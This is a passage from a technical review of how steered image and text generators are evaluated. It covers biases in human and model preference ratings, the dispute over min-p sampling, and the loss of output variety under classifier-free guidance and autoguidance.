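Training adjusts the weights so that the choices people made become more probable. The published score is the similarity multiplied by 100. CLIP models also usually learn a scale close to 100, so a one-point lead means about 73% of people should prefer the higher-scoring image.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used an equivalent formula and 136,892 comparisons. Its raters scored each image for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the set, whereas Wu, Hao and colleagues asked for rankings by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", with attention to image quality and the match to the prompt.

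In tests, HPS v2 matched people's choices 83.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. A model can predict choices better than one person because it learns from many people's choices, though Wu, Hao and colleagues also tuned its training settings on the test comparisons. People agreed more when the images differed more. They agreed 93% of the time when Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with a much weaker generator, and 65% when it was compared with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Studies of steering compare a model with itself, so they usually involve the close comparisons on which people agree least.

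### Higher scores from stronger guidance

For *Guidance Matters*, Xie and colleagues generated images with Stable Diffusion XL at several guidance scales. These are the HPS v2 scores for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse":

| Guidance scale | 5.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 score | 31.45 | 32.23 | 32.57 | 32.60 |

By the formula above, about 76% of people should prefer the last image to the first, although Xie and colleagues considered the last one visibly worse. On 100 other prompts, the average score rose from 28.51 at a scale of 5.5 to 29.05 at 8.9. In Wu, Hao and colleagues' benchmark, Stable Diffusion 2.0 beat version 1.4 by only 0.19 to 0.28 points, depending on the style of picture. The prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but raising the scale seems to increase the HPS v2 score more than switching from version 1.4 to 2.0 does.

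Part of the increase in scores with stronger guidance reflects a real improvement in the images. On GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, Stable Diffusion XL scored 55.8% at a guidance scale of 5.5 and between 56.1% and 59.6% at eight larger scales.

More saturated colour alone can also raise an image's score. Xie and colleagues took 20 real photographs and changed only their colour saturation. HPS v2 and ImageReward each gave significantly higher scores to more saturated versions of 14 of the photographs. This tests the rater-bias explanation because it reproduces a side effect of steering, higher saturation, without any steering. However, it doesn't establish how much of the gain from guidance comes from colour.

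The study had no human raters. Xie and colleagues themselves judged that the images got worse, with some support from FID, which measures how much a collection of images differs statistically from real ones. On 30,000 captions, FID worsened from 13.6 to 14.2 in one run with stronger guidance and to 16.1 in another, while HPS v2 scores rose. But FID also worsens when images lose variety, and people may still like a picture that looks less like a photograph. The study therefore shows that HPS v2 rewards strong guidance, but not that people would disagree with it. PickScore, another preference model, and an aesthetics predictor that ignores the prompt did not keep rising between guidance scales of 5.5 and 20.

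### Comparing methods at the same strength

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to classifier-free guidance and reported higher preference scores for them. Some of these methods may score higher only because they steer more strongly towards the prompt. To check, Xie and colleagues calculate an effective guidance scale for each method.

At each step, let $d$ be the difference between the noise the model predicts with the prompt and without it. Ordinary guidance starts from the prediction without the prompt and adds $\omega d$, where $\omega$ is the guidance scale. Let $m$ be the total change that another method makes from the same starting point. It splits into a part along $d$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

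$$m=\omega_e d+r,\qquad \omega_e=\frac{m\cdot d}{d\cdot d}.$$

If $d=(2,0)$ and the method adds $(16,3)$, its effective scale $\omega_e$ is 8. Ordinary guidance could produce all of this addition except $(0,3)$ by raising its scale. Xie and colleagues average $\omega_e$ over all steps and compare the method with ordinary guidance at that average scale.

The table gives results for Stable Diffusion XL on 100 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of requests from users of an image generator. Each win rate is an average over five automatic scores.

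| Method | Win rate against scale 5.5 | Win rate at matched scale | Effective scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Sampling | 73% | 69% | 13.5 |
| CFG++ | 61% | 58% | 8.9 |
| SAG | 60% | 52% | 8.1 |
| TDG (dummy method) | 57% | 48% | 8.3 |
| SEG | 52% | 47% | 6.1 |
| PAG | 52% | 45% | 6.0 |
| FreeU | 46% | 40% | 7.5 |
| APG | 41% | 38% | 15.1 |

At matched scales, six of the eight methods won about half of their comparisons or fewer, though four of those six had little or no advantage to begin with. Z-Sampling, which repeatedly reverses a denoising step and then redoes it with stronger guidance, kept most of its lead. Its lead was smaller on larger prompt sets, where it won 60% of matched comparisons on 200 prompts and 62% on 3,200. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, it won only 47% and 45% on the two sets tested. Its extra benefit may therefore depend on starting with a weaker model.

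Matching the scale doesn't remove the raters' bias. APG, which is designed to prevent oversaturated colours, produces images that beat those from ordinary guidance on HPS v2 only 20% of the time, both before and after matching. In the matched comparison, ordinary guidance used a scale of 15 and could score higher because of the vivid colours that APG removes. The test can detect a method that only strengthens guidance, but it may underrate one that reduces the side effects. Human raters would be needed to determine whether people find APG's images better.

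### A method built to win ratings

Xie and colleagues designed TDG, one of the methods in the table, as a dummy intervention. It deletes half of the prompt's tokens at random, runs the model on the rest, and combines that prediction with the usual two. They gave it the plausible rationale that a third prediction lets the sampler search a plane instead of a line. They chose its settings by searching for the highest HPS v2 win rate, and those settings also multiply the usual guidance scale by 1.8.

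TDG won 57% of comparisons with ordinary guidance at the usual scale, but 48% at the matched scale. On 3,200 prompts, the rates were 56% and 48%. The comparison at the usual scale could, on its own, make TDG look like an advance. The matched comparison indicates that, on average, deleting half the prompt raises these scores no more than strengthening ordinary guidance does. Xie and colleagues conclude that TDG doesn't improve the images, but that conclusion also relies on automatic scores.

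### Attractive faces

People's ratings can also depend on something other than quality. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) analysed rankings from 47 people. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces, then rated every face for attractiveness. The instructions described the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. By comparing only the photographs, Mannering and colleagues largely ruled out the possibility that the less attractive face ranked lower because a generator had drawn it badly.

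Participants tended to rank the more attractive photograph higher, both when told to rank by "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) and when told to rank by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). The difference in attractiveness between the higher- and lower-ranked photographs was larger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings.

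Mannering and colleagues then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. When they selected attractive generated faces and less attractive real ones, the generated faces led by 124 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When they selected real faces that were slightly more attractive than the generated ones, the real faces led by 12 points. Because they chose these match-ups deliberately, the results show a weakness that a leaderboard could have but don't measure the error in any existing one.

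Preference models have a similar bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 100 faces to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes, such as blond hair or a pointed nose. For four of the five preference models, including PickScore and a later version of HPS v2, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, between 0.49 and 0.68. For ImageReward, attractiveness ranked fourth, with a correlation of 0.30, which disappeared when each image had its own caption. The instructions for ImageReward's raters put the least weight on personal taste, which may explain the difference, though the models differ in other ways too. CLIP and an aesthetics predictor, included as controls, did not show this pattern.

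The bias can even override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues used ReNO, which raises a preference model's score by adjusting the random noise an image starts from, without changing the generator's weights. Their prompt was "a photo of an unattractive face", and their preference model was the later version of HPS v2. With one generator, PixArt-α, the average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a separate classifier. The preference score rose by more than a fifth, even though the images contradicted the prompt.

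### Longer answers

Ratings of text have similar problems. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists several known biases of model judges, such as favouring longer answers, their own writing, or answers in a particular position. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues designed a length-controlled score for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests, to correct for the bias towards longer answers.

The correction fits an equation to the judge's past choices, with the difference in length as one of its terms. It then recalculates the win rate with that term set to zero, as if both answers were equally long. Suppose the equation puts a model's log odds of winning at 0.8, and 0.6 of that comes from writing longer answers. The model's raw win rate would be 69%. Removing the length term would leave log odds of 0.2, for a corrected win rate of 55%.

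A length correction can go too far. If a longer answer won because it included a necessary step that the shorter one left out, the correction may attribute some of that advantage to length. It also leaves other biases in place, such as a judge's preference for predictable text. Karan and Du found that power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval, so longer answers are an unlikely explanation for the gain. But power sampling also makes text more predictable, and the judge may have rewarded that.

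### Familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested whether human raters prefer familiar wording. They took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. The researchers measured the probability a large pretrained model assigned to each response, as an indicator of how familiar its wording was.

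More probable responses tended to get higher helpfulness scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated the strength of this effect at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07. At face value, the first figure means that if one response's tokens are on average about 2.7 times as probable as another's, it has a 64% chance of getting the higher rating.

They attribute the effect to well-known findings in psychology. People come to like things they have seen often, and they tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. The data don't establish that this preference is a mistake, because two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or relevance, and the clearer one may also be more predictable. Some of the effect could therefore reflect real quality.

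Whatever its cause, such a taste would favour sharpened outputs. Suppose a rater's score for an output $x$ is

$$s(x)=u(x)+a\log p(x),$$

where $u$ is the output's usefulness, $p$ is its probability under the unsteered model, and $a$ is the strength of the taste for familiar text. Sharpening uses $\log p$ as its steering signal. By the covariance rule for steering, the average score changes with the strength of sharpening at the rate

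$$\operatorname{Cov}(u,\log p)+a\operatorname{Var}(\log p).$$

The second term is never negative if $a$ is positive. If $a$ is 0.5 and the variance is 4, familiarity alone adds 2 to the rating per unit of strength. The rating would still rise if usefulness fell by less than 2 per unit.

Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of score to explain why models become less varied after training on human ratings. The standard training method uses a penalty of strength $\beta$ to keep the model close to its starting point. Among equally useful answers, the ideal result is the power distribution of the starting model, with power $1+a/\beta$. If $a$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the power is 3. The measured value of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because it applies to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer.

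Model judges also appear to favour predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites work by Wataoka and colleagues, who found that judges seem to prefer their own writing because they favour text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. According to its title, instruction training and similar steps make a model's writing more predictable but "barely" change what it prefers as a judge. More predictable text doesn't always score higher, though. In Karan and Du's tests, lowering the temperature, which also makes text more predictable, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on AlpacaEval.

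### When MAUVE and people disagree

Part of contrastive decoding's reputation rests on its MAUVE scores, which compare a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, tested contrastive decoding against contrastive search, which needs no weak model. Contrastive search considers the few most probable next tokens and penalises those whose activations resemble those of earlier tokens, which discourages repetition.

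Su and Xu generated text from GPT-2 XL with both methods. Four people then compared the results on 150 prompts in total and judged which text a human was more likely to have written.

| Type of text | MAUVE, contrastive decoding | MAUVE, contrastive search | People chose contrastive decoding | People chose contrastive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 92.2 | 84.1 | 29.5% | 68.5% |
| Wikipedia | 91.5 | 78.0 | 33.0% | 65.0% |
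| Stories | 93.2 | 84.7 | 32.0% | 67.0% |

Contrastive decoding had the highest MAUVE scores on all three types of text, but people chose contrastive search about twice as often as contrastive decoding. Su and Xu conclude that MAUVE does not accurately reflect human preferences. Part of the disagreement may arise because the MAUVE scores covered only the first 128 tokens of each text, while the texts ran to as many as 256. In the example that Su and Xu print, the contrastive decoding passage gets more repetitive as it goes on, with several consecutive sentences beginning "The drones would". If raters read that far, they saw repetition that was largely outside the portion used for the MAUVE scores.

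MAUVE also measures a property of the whole collection of texts. A method can produce texts that each look natural but are more alike than human texts are, and someone who reads two at a time would not notice.

The raters' choices are consistent with a preference for familiar text. The contrastive search texts were more predictable under a separate language model, which assigned them an average log-probability of −1.56 per token on the Wikipedia prompts, compared with −2.19 for contrastive decoding. They were also slightly less repetitive. Su had helped to develop contrastive search, so an independent replication would strengthen the result. The result doesn't overturn the earlier finding that people prefer contrastive decoding to nucleus sampling, which matches the MAUVE ranking.

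### The dispute over min-p sampling

Small advantages in human ratings are easy to overstate, as a later dispute shows. In *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), Nguyen and colleagues introduced min-p sampling, which applies the plausibility cutoff from contrastive decoding without the contrast. They reported better quality and more diversity than with other sampling methods, especially at high temperatures. In the conference abstract, they describe "a clear preference for min-p sampling" among human raters. The paper was among the highest-scoring submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

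*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the data. The original paper had left out a third of the raters' scores, which were for text from plain sampling with no cutoff. Its single statistical test also pooled all the settings, including one in which the main rival, nucleus sampling, used a poorly chosen cutoff.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 tests, comparing min-p with both other sampling methods on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was significantly better in five of them, but in only one after a correction for running 12 tests. That test compared its quality with that of plain sampling at a temperature of 3, where improbable tokens are common and a cutoff should help most. The other four results are still some evidence for min-p, because if it had no advantage, only about 0.6 of the 12 tests should have come out significant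 by chance. However, the tests are not independent, since the same people supplied all the scores. The ratings are compatible with a small benefit in some settings, but they don't support the original claim that min-p scored consistently higher.

In response, Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to a table and ran a second human study with longer texts, different settings and a new scoring guide. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p led in that study mainly in settings where every method scored worse than in other settings. A user who could choose the temperature would gain nothing from min-p. Nguyen and colleagues also withdrew a claim, based on a search for the phrase "min-p", that more than 54,000 software repositories used the method.

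The two groups also disagreed about accuracy on the GSM8K word problems. Schaeffer and colleagues tested models from four families, with 31 temperatures and up to six cutoff values for each method. They compared each method's best score after giving every method the same number of settings to try, and min-p performed about as well as the others. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompts used a format suited only to Llama models. With the standard format, min-p did better on 2 of 12 models, and the results were otherwise nearly the same.

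For the comparison scored by a model judge, Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for nucleus sampling. They reported the higher of two scores for min-p, 52.0% rather than 50.1%, and the lower of two for nucleus sampling, 50.1% rather than 50.4%. Using the higher score for both narrows the gap only from 1.9 points to 1.6. But the paper gave no margins of error, so even the original gap might have been due to chance.

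In a blog post with the same title as the reanalysis, Schaeffer (2025) says the work began after a student spent three months trying to improve min-p. The student came to believe that all sampling methods were roughly equal and that selective reporting could make any of them look best. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the methods are about equal when tuned equally, but say this needs more research.

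### When a rater's taste is an error

A rating can be wrong only by some standard, and sometimes the instructions to raters set one. People who ranked attractive faces higher when asked about image fidelity were partly answering a different question. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, points out that all raters can do this at once, so agreement among them doesn't rule it out. The user's request can also set a standard. Someone who asks for an unattractive face and gets an attractive one has received the wrong picture, even if many people would enjoy looking at it.

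Aesthetic preference has no such standard. If people like vivid colours, as the psychological research cited by Xie and colleagues suggests, a higher score for a vivid picture is correct, and calling the picture oversaturated is just another opinion. But a preference model can still be wrong about what people like. People may enjoy slightly stronger colours and dislike the extreme ones at a guidance scale of 20, while the model's score keeps rising. Researchers would have to show people those images to find out.

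People's quick choices may also differ from what they would choose with more care. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. It also says that a forced choice can produce a rating where no preference exists, and recommends an "unsure" option. In the study of faces, people who took longer showed less bias towards attractive faces, but the trend was not statistically significant. If a preference for long answers or bright pictures disappeared when raters had more time, that would be good evidence that the preference was an error.

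Even with careful raters, it can be hard to separate style from substance. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, acknowledges this problem for open-ended requests. Familiar wording, for example, often makes an answer easier to follow, and improbable text is often incoherent. But readers who believe a factual claim because it reads smoothly are making a mistake, since smoothness is not evidence of truth. The number of outputs also matters, since someone might choose the most familiar joke in every pair and still not want to hear the same joke every time.

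Even a real preference is weak evidence about the generator's abilities. Recolouring a photograph can raise its HPS v2 score without using a generator. If people like the result, the change is worth making, but it doesn't mean an image model had a hidden ability to make better pictures.

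## What guided and sharpened outputs lose in variety

Suppose ten people each ask a language model for a story idea, and each gets a well-written proposal about a lighthouse keeper who finds a stranger's letters. If ten raters each see one proposal and give it 8 out of 10, the average is 8, the same as it would be for ten different ideas of equal quality. Raters who compare one output from each of two methods would also miss the repetition, because they never see two outputs from the same method.

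The average rating is $\sum_x q(x)\,s(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability of output $x$ and $s(x)$ is its rating. It is highest when all the probability is on the best-rated output. Narrowing a method's outputs can therefore raise its average rating, and the loss of variety does not itself lower it. Detecting that loss requires measuring a set of outputs together.

### Measures for images

The most common measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A network called Inception turns every image into a list of features. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of these features in real and generated images:

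$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

A lower FID is better. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A generator with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an FID of 0.25 because its images vary too little. A generator with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has the same FID because its images are wrong on average, even though they vary as much as the real ones. Researchers often repeat the calculation with features from DINOv2, a newer network.

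Precision and recall measure realism and variety separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. A generator that drew only perfect standing dogs would have high precision but low recall, because it would miss all the other poses. But recall depends on whether the generator produces a kind of image, not how often. If 95% of its dogs were standing and the other 5% covered the remaining poses, recall could still be high.

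### Measures for text

For text, a simple measure of variety is the share of n-grams (sequences of $n$ words) that are distinct. "The old man left" and "the old man stayed" contain six two-word sequences, four of them different, so the score is 0.67. Two versions of the lighthouse story in different words would score close to 1 even though the plot is the same, and so would nonsense. *Control the Temperature* (2025) is less likely to reward nonsense because it measures variety only among correct answers.

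Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each output shares with the others, so a higher score means less variety. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) shows that self-BLEU can rise even as repetition within each text falls. Under greedy decoding, GPT-2 had a repetition score of 0.584 and a self-BLEU of 0.65. Training against repetition nearly eliminated it within each text, cutting that score to 0.004, but made the texts more alike, raising self-BLEU to 0.78.

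Other measures compare meanings. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the Vendi score to vectors that represent the meaning of stories. The score is the effective number of different outputs in a set, so ten identical stories score 1 and ten with nothing in common score 10. It depends on which differences the vectors capture. People can also judge variety directly, but *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) found that people underrate the variety of low-quality sets and struggle to judge more than ten responses.

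### The trade-off in the original guidance paper

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced the method as a way to trade variety for quality. They generated 50,000 images at each guidance scale with a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. The class label takes the place of a prompt. These are some of their results at a resolution of 128 × 128, with guidance scales converted so that 1 means no guidance:

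| Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

The Inception score is high when a classifier can label each image confidently and the images together cover many classes. It doesn't measure variety within a class, so a model that kept repeating one perfect picture of each class would get the top score. Guidance favours images whose label is easy to guess, so it is unsurprising that this score rises.

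FID improved with mild guidance and then worsened. At a scale of 2 it was close to its unguided value, although the images were very different. Ho and Salimans judged the loss of variety by looking at samples, and the saturated colours of strongly guided images may also have raised FID. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) measured variety more directly and found that recall and the Vendi score both fell as the guidance scale of Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 3.5 to 7.5.

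People comparing single images prefer stronger guidance than the level that gives the best FID. In *Guidance as Variance Matching*, Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues (2026) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had its best FID, 13.40, at a scale of 1.6. FID worsened to 20.15 at a scale of 4.14, yet in a blind study with 41 people, the higher scale led by 174 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. Recall fell as the scale rose above 2, but voters had little chance to notice the lost variety because each vote compared only one image from each of two settings. The voters' liking for vivid images may also have contributed to their preference.

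Reduced variety alone doesn't explain why guided images look better, so guidance must be doing something more selective. In a diffusion model, the closest equivalents to lowering the temperature are scaling up the model's predictions and reducing the random noise added during sampling. Ho and Salimans cite earlier work in which both changes produced blurry, poor images.

### Guidance at some noise levels only

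A diffusion sampler decides the overall composition early, when the noise is high, and adds fine detail late. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that guidance is most harmful at the start. The predictions with and without the prompt differ greatly at that stage, and amplifying the difference drives the samples towards a few "template images". In the middle, guidance makes the details clearer, and near the end it has little effect.

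In a one-dimensional example with two clusters and perfect predictions, a guidance scale of 6 almost eliminated one cluster, and switching guidance off at high noise levels restored it. Network errors therefore can't be the only cause of lost variety.

With EDM2-XXL, a large ImageNet model, limiting guidance to six of the 32 sampling steps improved FID from 1.81 to 1.40. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues attribute the improvement in the DINOv2 distance mainly to better recall, with little change in precision. Lucky tuning probably doesn't explain the gains, although each comparison used the best settings they could find and the new method has three settings to tune instead of one. When they halved or doubled the number of steps for a smaller model, the best interval for guidance stayed the same and the gains were similar.

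Late guidance can still reduce variety in the details. In an example from *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025), strengthening guidance late in sampling made the flying cars in a futuristic city nearly identical across images.

### Guidance by a weaker version of the same model

Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, replaced the prediction without a prompt with one from a smaller, less-trained version of the model. Both versions receive the same prompt, so the difference between them doesn't directly emphasise the prompt. Karras and colleagues call the method autoguidance. Its FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 was lower than that of either form of classifier-free guidance:

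| Method | EDM2-S (small) | EDM2-XXL (large) |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 2.56 | 1.91 |
| Classifier-free guidance, all steps | 2.23 | 1.81 |
| Classifier-free guidance, middle steps | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 1.25 |

One explanation is that training pushes the model to cover all of the data, including regions it learns badly. Sampling from those regions gives broken images. A weaker version of the model should make similar but larger errors in the same places. Moving the stronger model's prediction away from the weaker one's would then correct the stronger model's errors, and would change nothing where the two agree.

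Suppose the ideal prediction for a pixel is 10, the strong model predicts 11 and the weak one predicts 13. A guidance scale of 1.5 gives $13+1.5\times(11-13)=10$, which removes the error. Such a correction does not inherently favour typical images over unusual ones, so it should preserve variety.

To test whether guidance can cancel an error that two models share, Karras and colleagues damaged EDM2-S. Randomly switching off 5% of its internal values raised FID from 2.56 to 4.98, and switching off 10% raised it to 15.00. Guiding the less damaged version with the more damaged one brought FID back to 2.55. FID recovered almost as well when both versions instead had noise added to their inputs, again in different amounts. When one version had missing values and the other had noisy inputs, guidance didn't help. This is good evidence that guidance can cancel a shared error, but the experiment created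 that error by design.

The evidence on variety was weaker. Karras and colleagues relied on FID, a two-dimensional example and a visual comparison of images, and suggested measuring precision and recall in future work.

### Whether the two models share their errors

In November 2026, Backour and colleagues used undamaged models to test the explanation that guidance cancels shared errors. They guided EDM2-S with the smaller EDM2-XS on ImageNet and used the much larger EDM2-XL as a stand-in for the ideal prediction. If the explanation were correct, guided predictions should have moved closer to EDM2-XL's.

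Guidance moved the predictions further from the correct values at the scale with the best FID, 1.7, where the squared error was 2.1 to 2.5 times that of EDM2-S alone. The error was lowest at a scale of 0.75, which mixes the two models' predictions instead of amplifying their difference. The weaker model repeated only about 0.6 of the stronger model's error and added its own error of similar size. In the pixel example, where the correct value is 10, a weak model that repeated 0.6 of the strong model's error would predict 10.6. Guidance at 1.5 would then give 11.2, which is further off than the strong model's 11.

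Many clean images could have produced a given noisy one, and the model learns to predict their average. These averages vary less than real images. Backour and colleagues propose that guidance improves images by restoring the missing variation, and they choose the guidance scale that makes predictions vary as much as the data. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this rule gives a scale of 7.44, and the published setting is 7.5. Across eleven models, the rule's scales closely follow the published ones.

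Their account also predicts that two models can sometimes both improve by moving away from each other, whereas error correction should help only one of the two. Stable Diffusion 1.5 and CommonCanvas, a model trained on different images, each improved when steered away from the other. So did two small ImageNet models that differed only in their random seeds, though this gain disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's weights over a longer stretch of training.

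However, the rule fails on the models that made autoguidance famous. For EDM2-XXL it recommends scales nearly five times as high as the published ones, and FID gets much worse. The same test provides the precision and recall that Karras and colleagues left out, here with DINOv2 features:

| Guidance of EDM2-XXL | Scale | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free, published scale | 1.20 | 0.799 | 0.784 |
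| Classifier-free, rule's scale | 5.73 | 0.875 | 0.485 |
| Autoguidance, published scale | 2.05 | 0.807 | 0.836 |
| Autoguidance, rule's scale | 9.45 | 0.684 | 0.771 |

At the published scales, autoguidance and classifier-free guidance have almost the same precision, but autoguidance has higher recall. With Inception features, autoguidance still has higher recall (0.737, against 0.685) but lower precision (0.751, against 0.793). At excessive strength, classifier-free guidance mostly loses variety, while autoguidance mostly spoils the images. The claim that autoguidance preserves more variety is therefore better supported than the explanation for it. The table doesn't include unguided results, so it doesn't show whether autoguidance preserves all of the original variety.

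Backour and colleagues explain why guidance may reduce variety. A fixed pair of models makes similar corrections to similar noisy images, which can push neighbouring samples towards the same result. In their two-dimensional example, samples gathered in fewer clusters as the guidance scale rose, even though both models were trained on the same data and used no prompt.

When a text model is steered away from a weaker version of itself, the weaker version's lack of variety can be useful. *How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) tried this method, called autoguidance, on diffusion models that write text. It worked only when the weaker version came from early in training, when the model was still repeating phrases. Steering away from that version apparently makes the text less repetitive, much as contrastive decoding does by steering away from a small language model.

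### Quality rises with likelihood, then falls

Sharpening a language model should improve its text as long as people prefer the model's more probable outputs. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) tested how far this holds by asking crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations, ranging from very improbable to very probable.

Ratings of continuations rose with their log-probability up to about −58, then fell. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples passed this peak, but a method that searches for the most probable text will often pass it. One continuation at −229 was gibberish, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 mostly repeated the prompt.

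One study compared decoding methods at equal variety, measured by entropy (the average negative log-probability of the outputs), using over 38,000 paired ratings across 20 settings. Plain sampling had the most variety and the lowest ratings. Lowering the temperature or discarding improbable tokens improved the ratings but reduced variety, and the choice of method made little difference over a wide range of entropy. The methods differed only at low entropy, where nucleus sampling was rated highest.

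One of their methods sampled from the power distribution over whole texts and discarded those beyond the turning point. At equal entropy, raters liked its text less than that of any other method. Power sampling later did well on mathematics, where problems, unlike passages of prose, have a right answer that probable solutions often reach. The fixed cutoff, which removed nearly half of the samples for some prompts, may also have contributed to the poor ratings.

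GPT-2 is an old model, and the raters agreed only weakly, but newer work finds similar failures. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) reports that text becomes nonsensical when variety is too high and artificially repetitive when it is too low. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) found that in one case token entropy did not reveal repetitive text, even though likelihood scores from two models agreed. When the paper grouped outputs by meaning and scored quality separately, only some of the gains from sharpening remained.

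Text answers can also improve without becoming more alike. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), models of 8 and 70 billion parameters trained with rewards for both quality and variety gave better and more varied answers than models trained with standard reinforcement learning. This training changes the models' weights, so it isn't steering.

### A steering vector that repeated a pose

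Activation steering can narrow outputs too. Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, steered an image model that takes no prompt towards the kuvasz, a large white dog. They first used a difference of means, subtracting the average activations for all images from those for kuvasz images. Many of the resulting images showed a dog standing in profile, and a classifier recognised only 6.2% of all the results as kuvasz. Using a direction learned by training a classifier on the activations raised this to 30.5% and produced visibly more varied poses.

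A simplified model in the paper suggests that this happens because the learned direction gives less weight than the difference of means does to features that vary widely within a class. For example, if pose differs from the average by 4 with a variance of 8, and coat differs by 2 with a variance of 1, the difference of means mostly changes the pose. The learned direction divides each difference by its variance, which gives 0.5 for pose and 2 for coat, so it mostly changes the coat.

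This comparison covers one breed. Wang and colleagues judged the poses by eye, but they measured recall on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Their full method, which also adjusts the image directly at high noise, reached the target class 96.6% of the time with a recall of 0.442. Guidance by a classifier's gradients reached it 86.0% of the time with a recall of 0.430. So the more accurate method did not produce less variety, although they gave no recall for the unsteered model.

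### Comparing methods at equal variety

A fair comparison varies the strength of each method and plots quality against variety. Suppose a steered language model gets an average rating of 7.8 and a Vendi score (a measure of variety) of 4, while the unsteered model at temperature 1 gets a rating of 7.0 and a Vendi score of 8. If the unsteered model at temperature 0.7 gets a rating of 7.9 and a Vendi score of 4, then steering has no advantage over lowering the temperature, despite the 0.8-point gain in rating.

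Two methods need to be compared at more than one level of variety, because they can score about the same at high variety and differently at low variety, as Zhang and colleagues found. *Guidance Matters* matches the effective guidance scale instead, but two methods at the same scale can still differ in variety.

### When variety matters to a user

Zhang and colleagues express the user's aim as

$$G=Q+\lambda H,$$

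where $Q$ is average quality, $H$ is entropy and $\lambda$ is the value of variety for the task. For translation, $\lambda$ may be close to zero, because one accurate version is usually enough. In conversation it is higher. "I don't know" is often a reasonable reply, but a chatbot that always gave it would be useless.

Variety also matters when someone wants several options. If each story idea has an independent 20% chance of appealing to a writer, ten ideas give an 89% chance that at least one will. Suppose steering raises the chance for each idea to 30% but makes all ten nearly identical. The steered model is better for a writer who asks once, but a writer who asks ten times still has only about a 30% chance of getting an appealing idea. Pass@k can show the same reversal on problems with right answers.

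Ho and Salimans warn that reduced variety may do harm where part of the data is already underrepresented. If 10% of a model's images show a less common form of something and 90% show the usual one, squaring those shares and rescaling them to total 100% leaves the less common form with about 1%. A user who asks for one picture may be satisfied with it, and can't tell from it that the less common form has almost disappeared from the model's output.

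## Attempts to recover an ability known to exist

Some models come in two versions, one of which performs much better than the other. Researchers can steer the weaker version and measure how much of the gap they close:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{A_{\text{steered}}-A_{\text{unsteered}}}{A_{\text{target}}-A_{\text{unsteered}}}.$$

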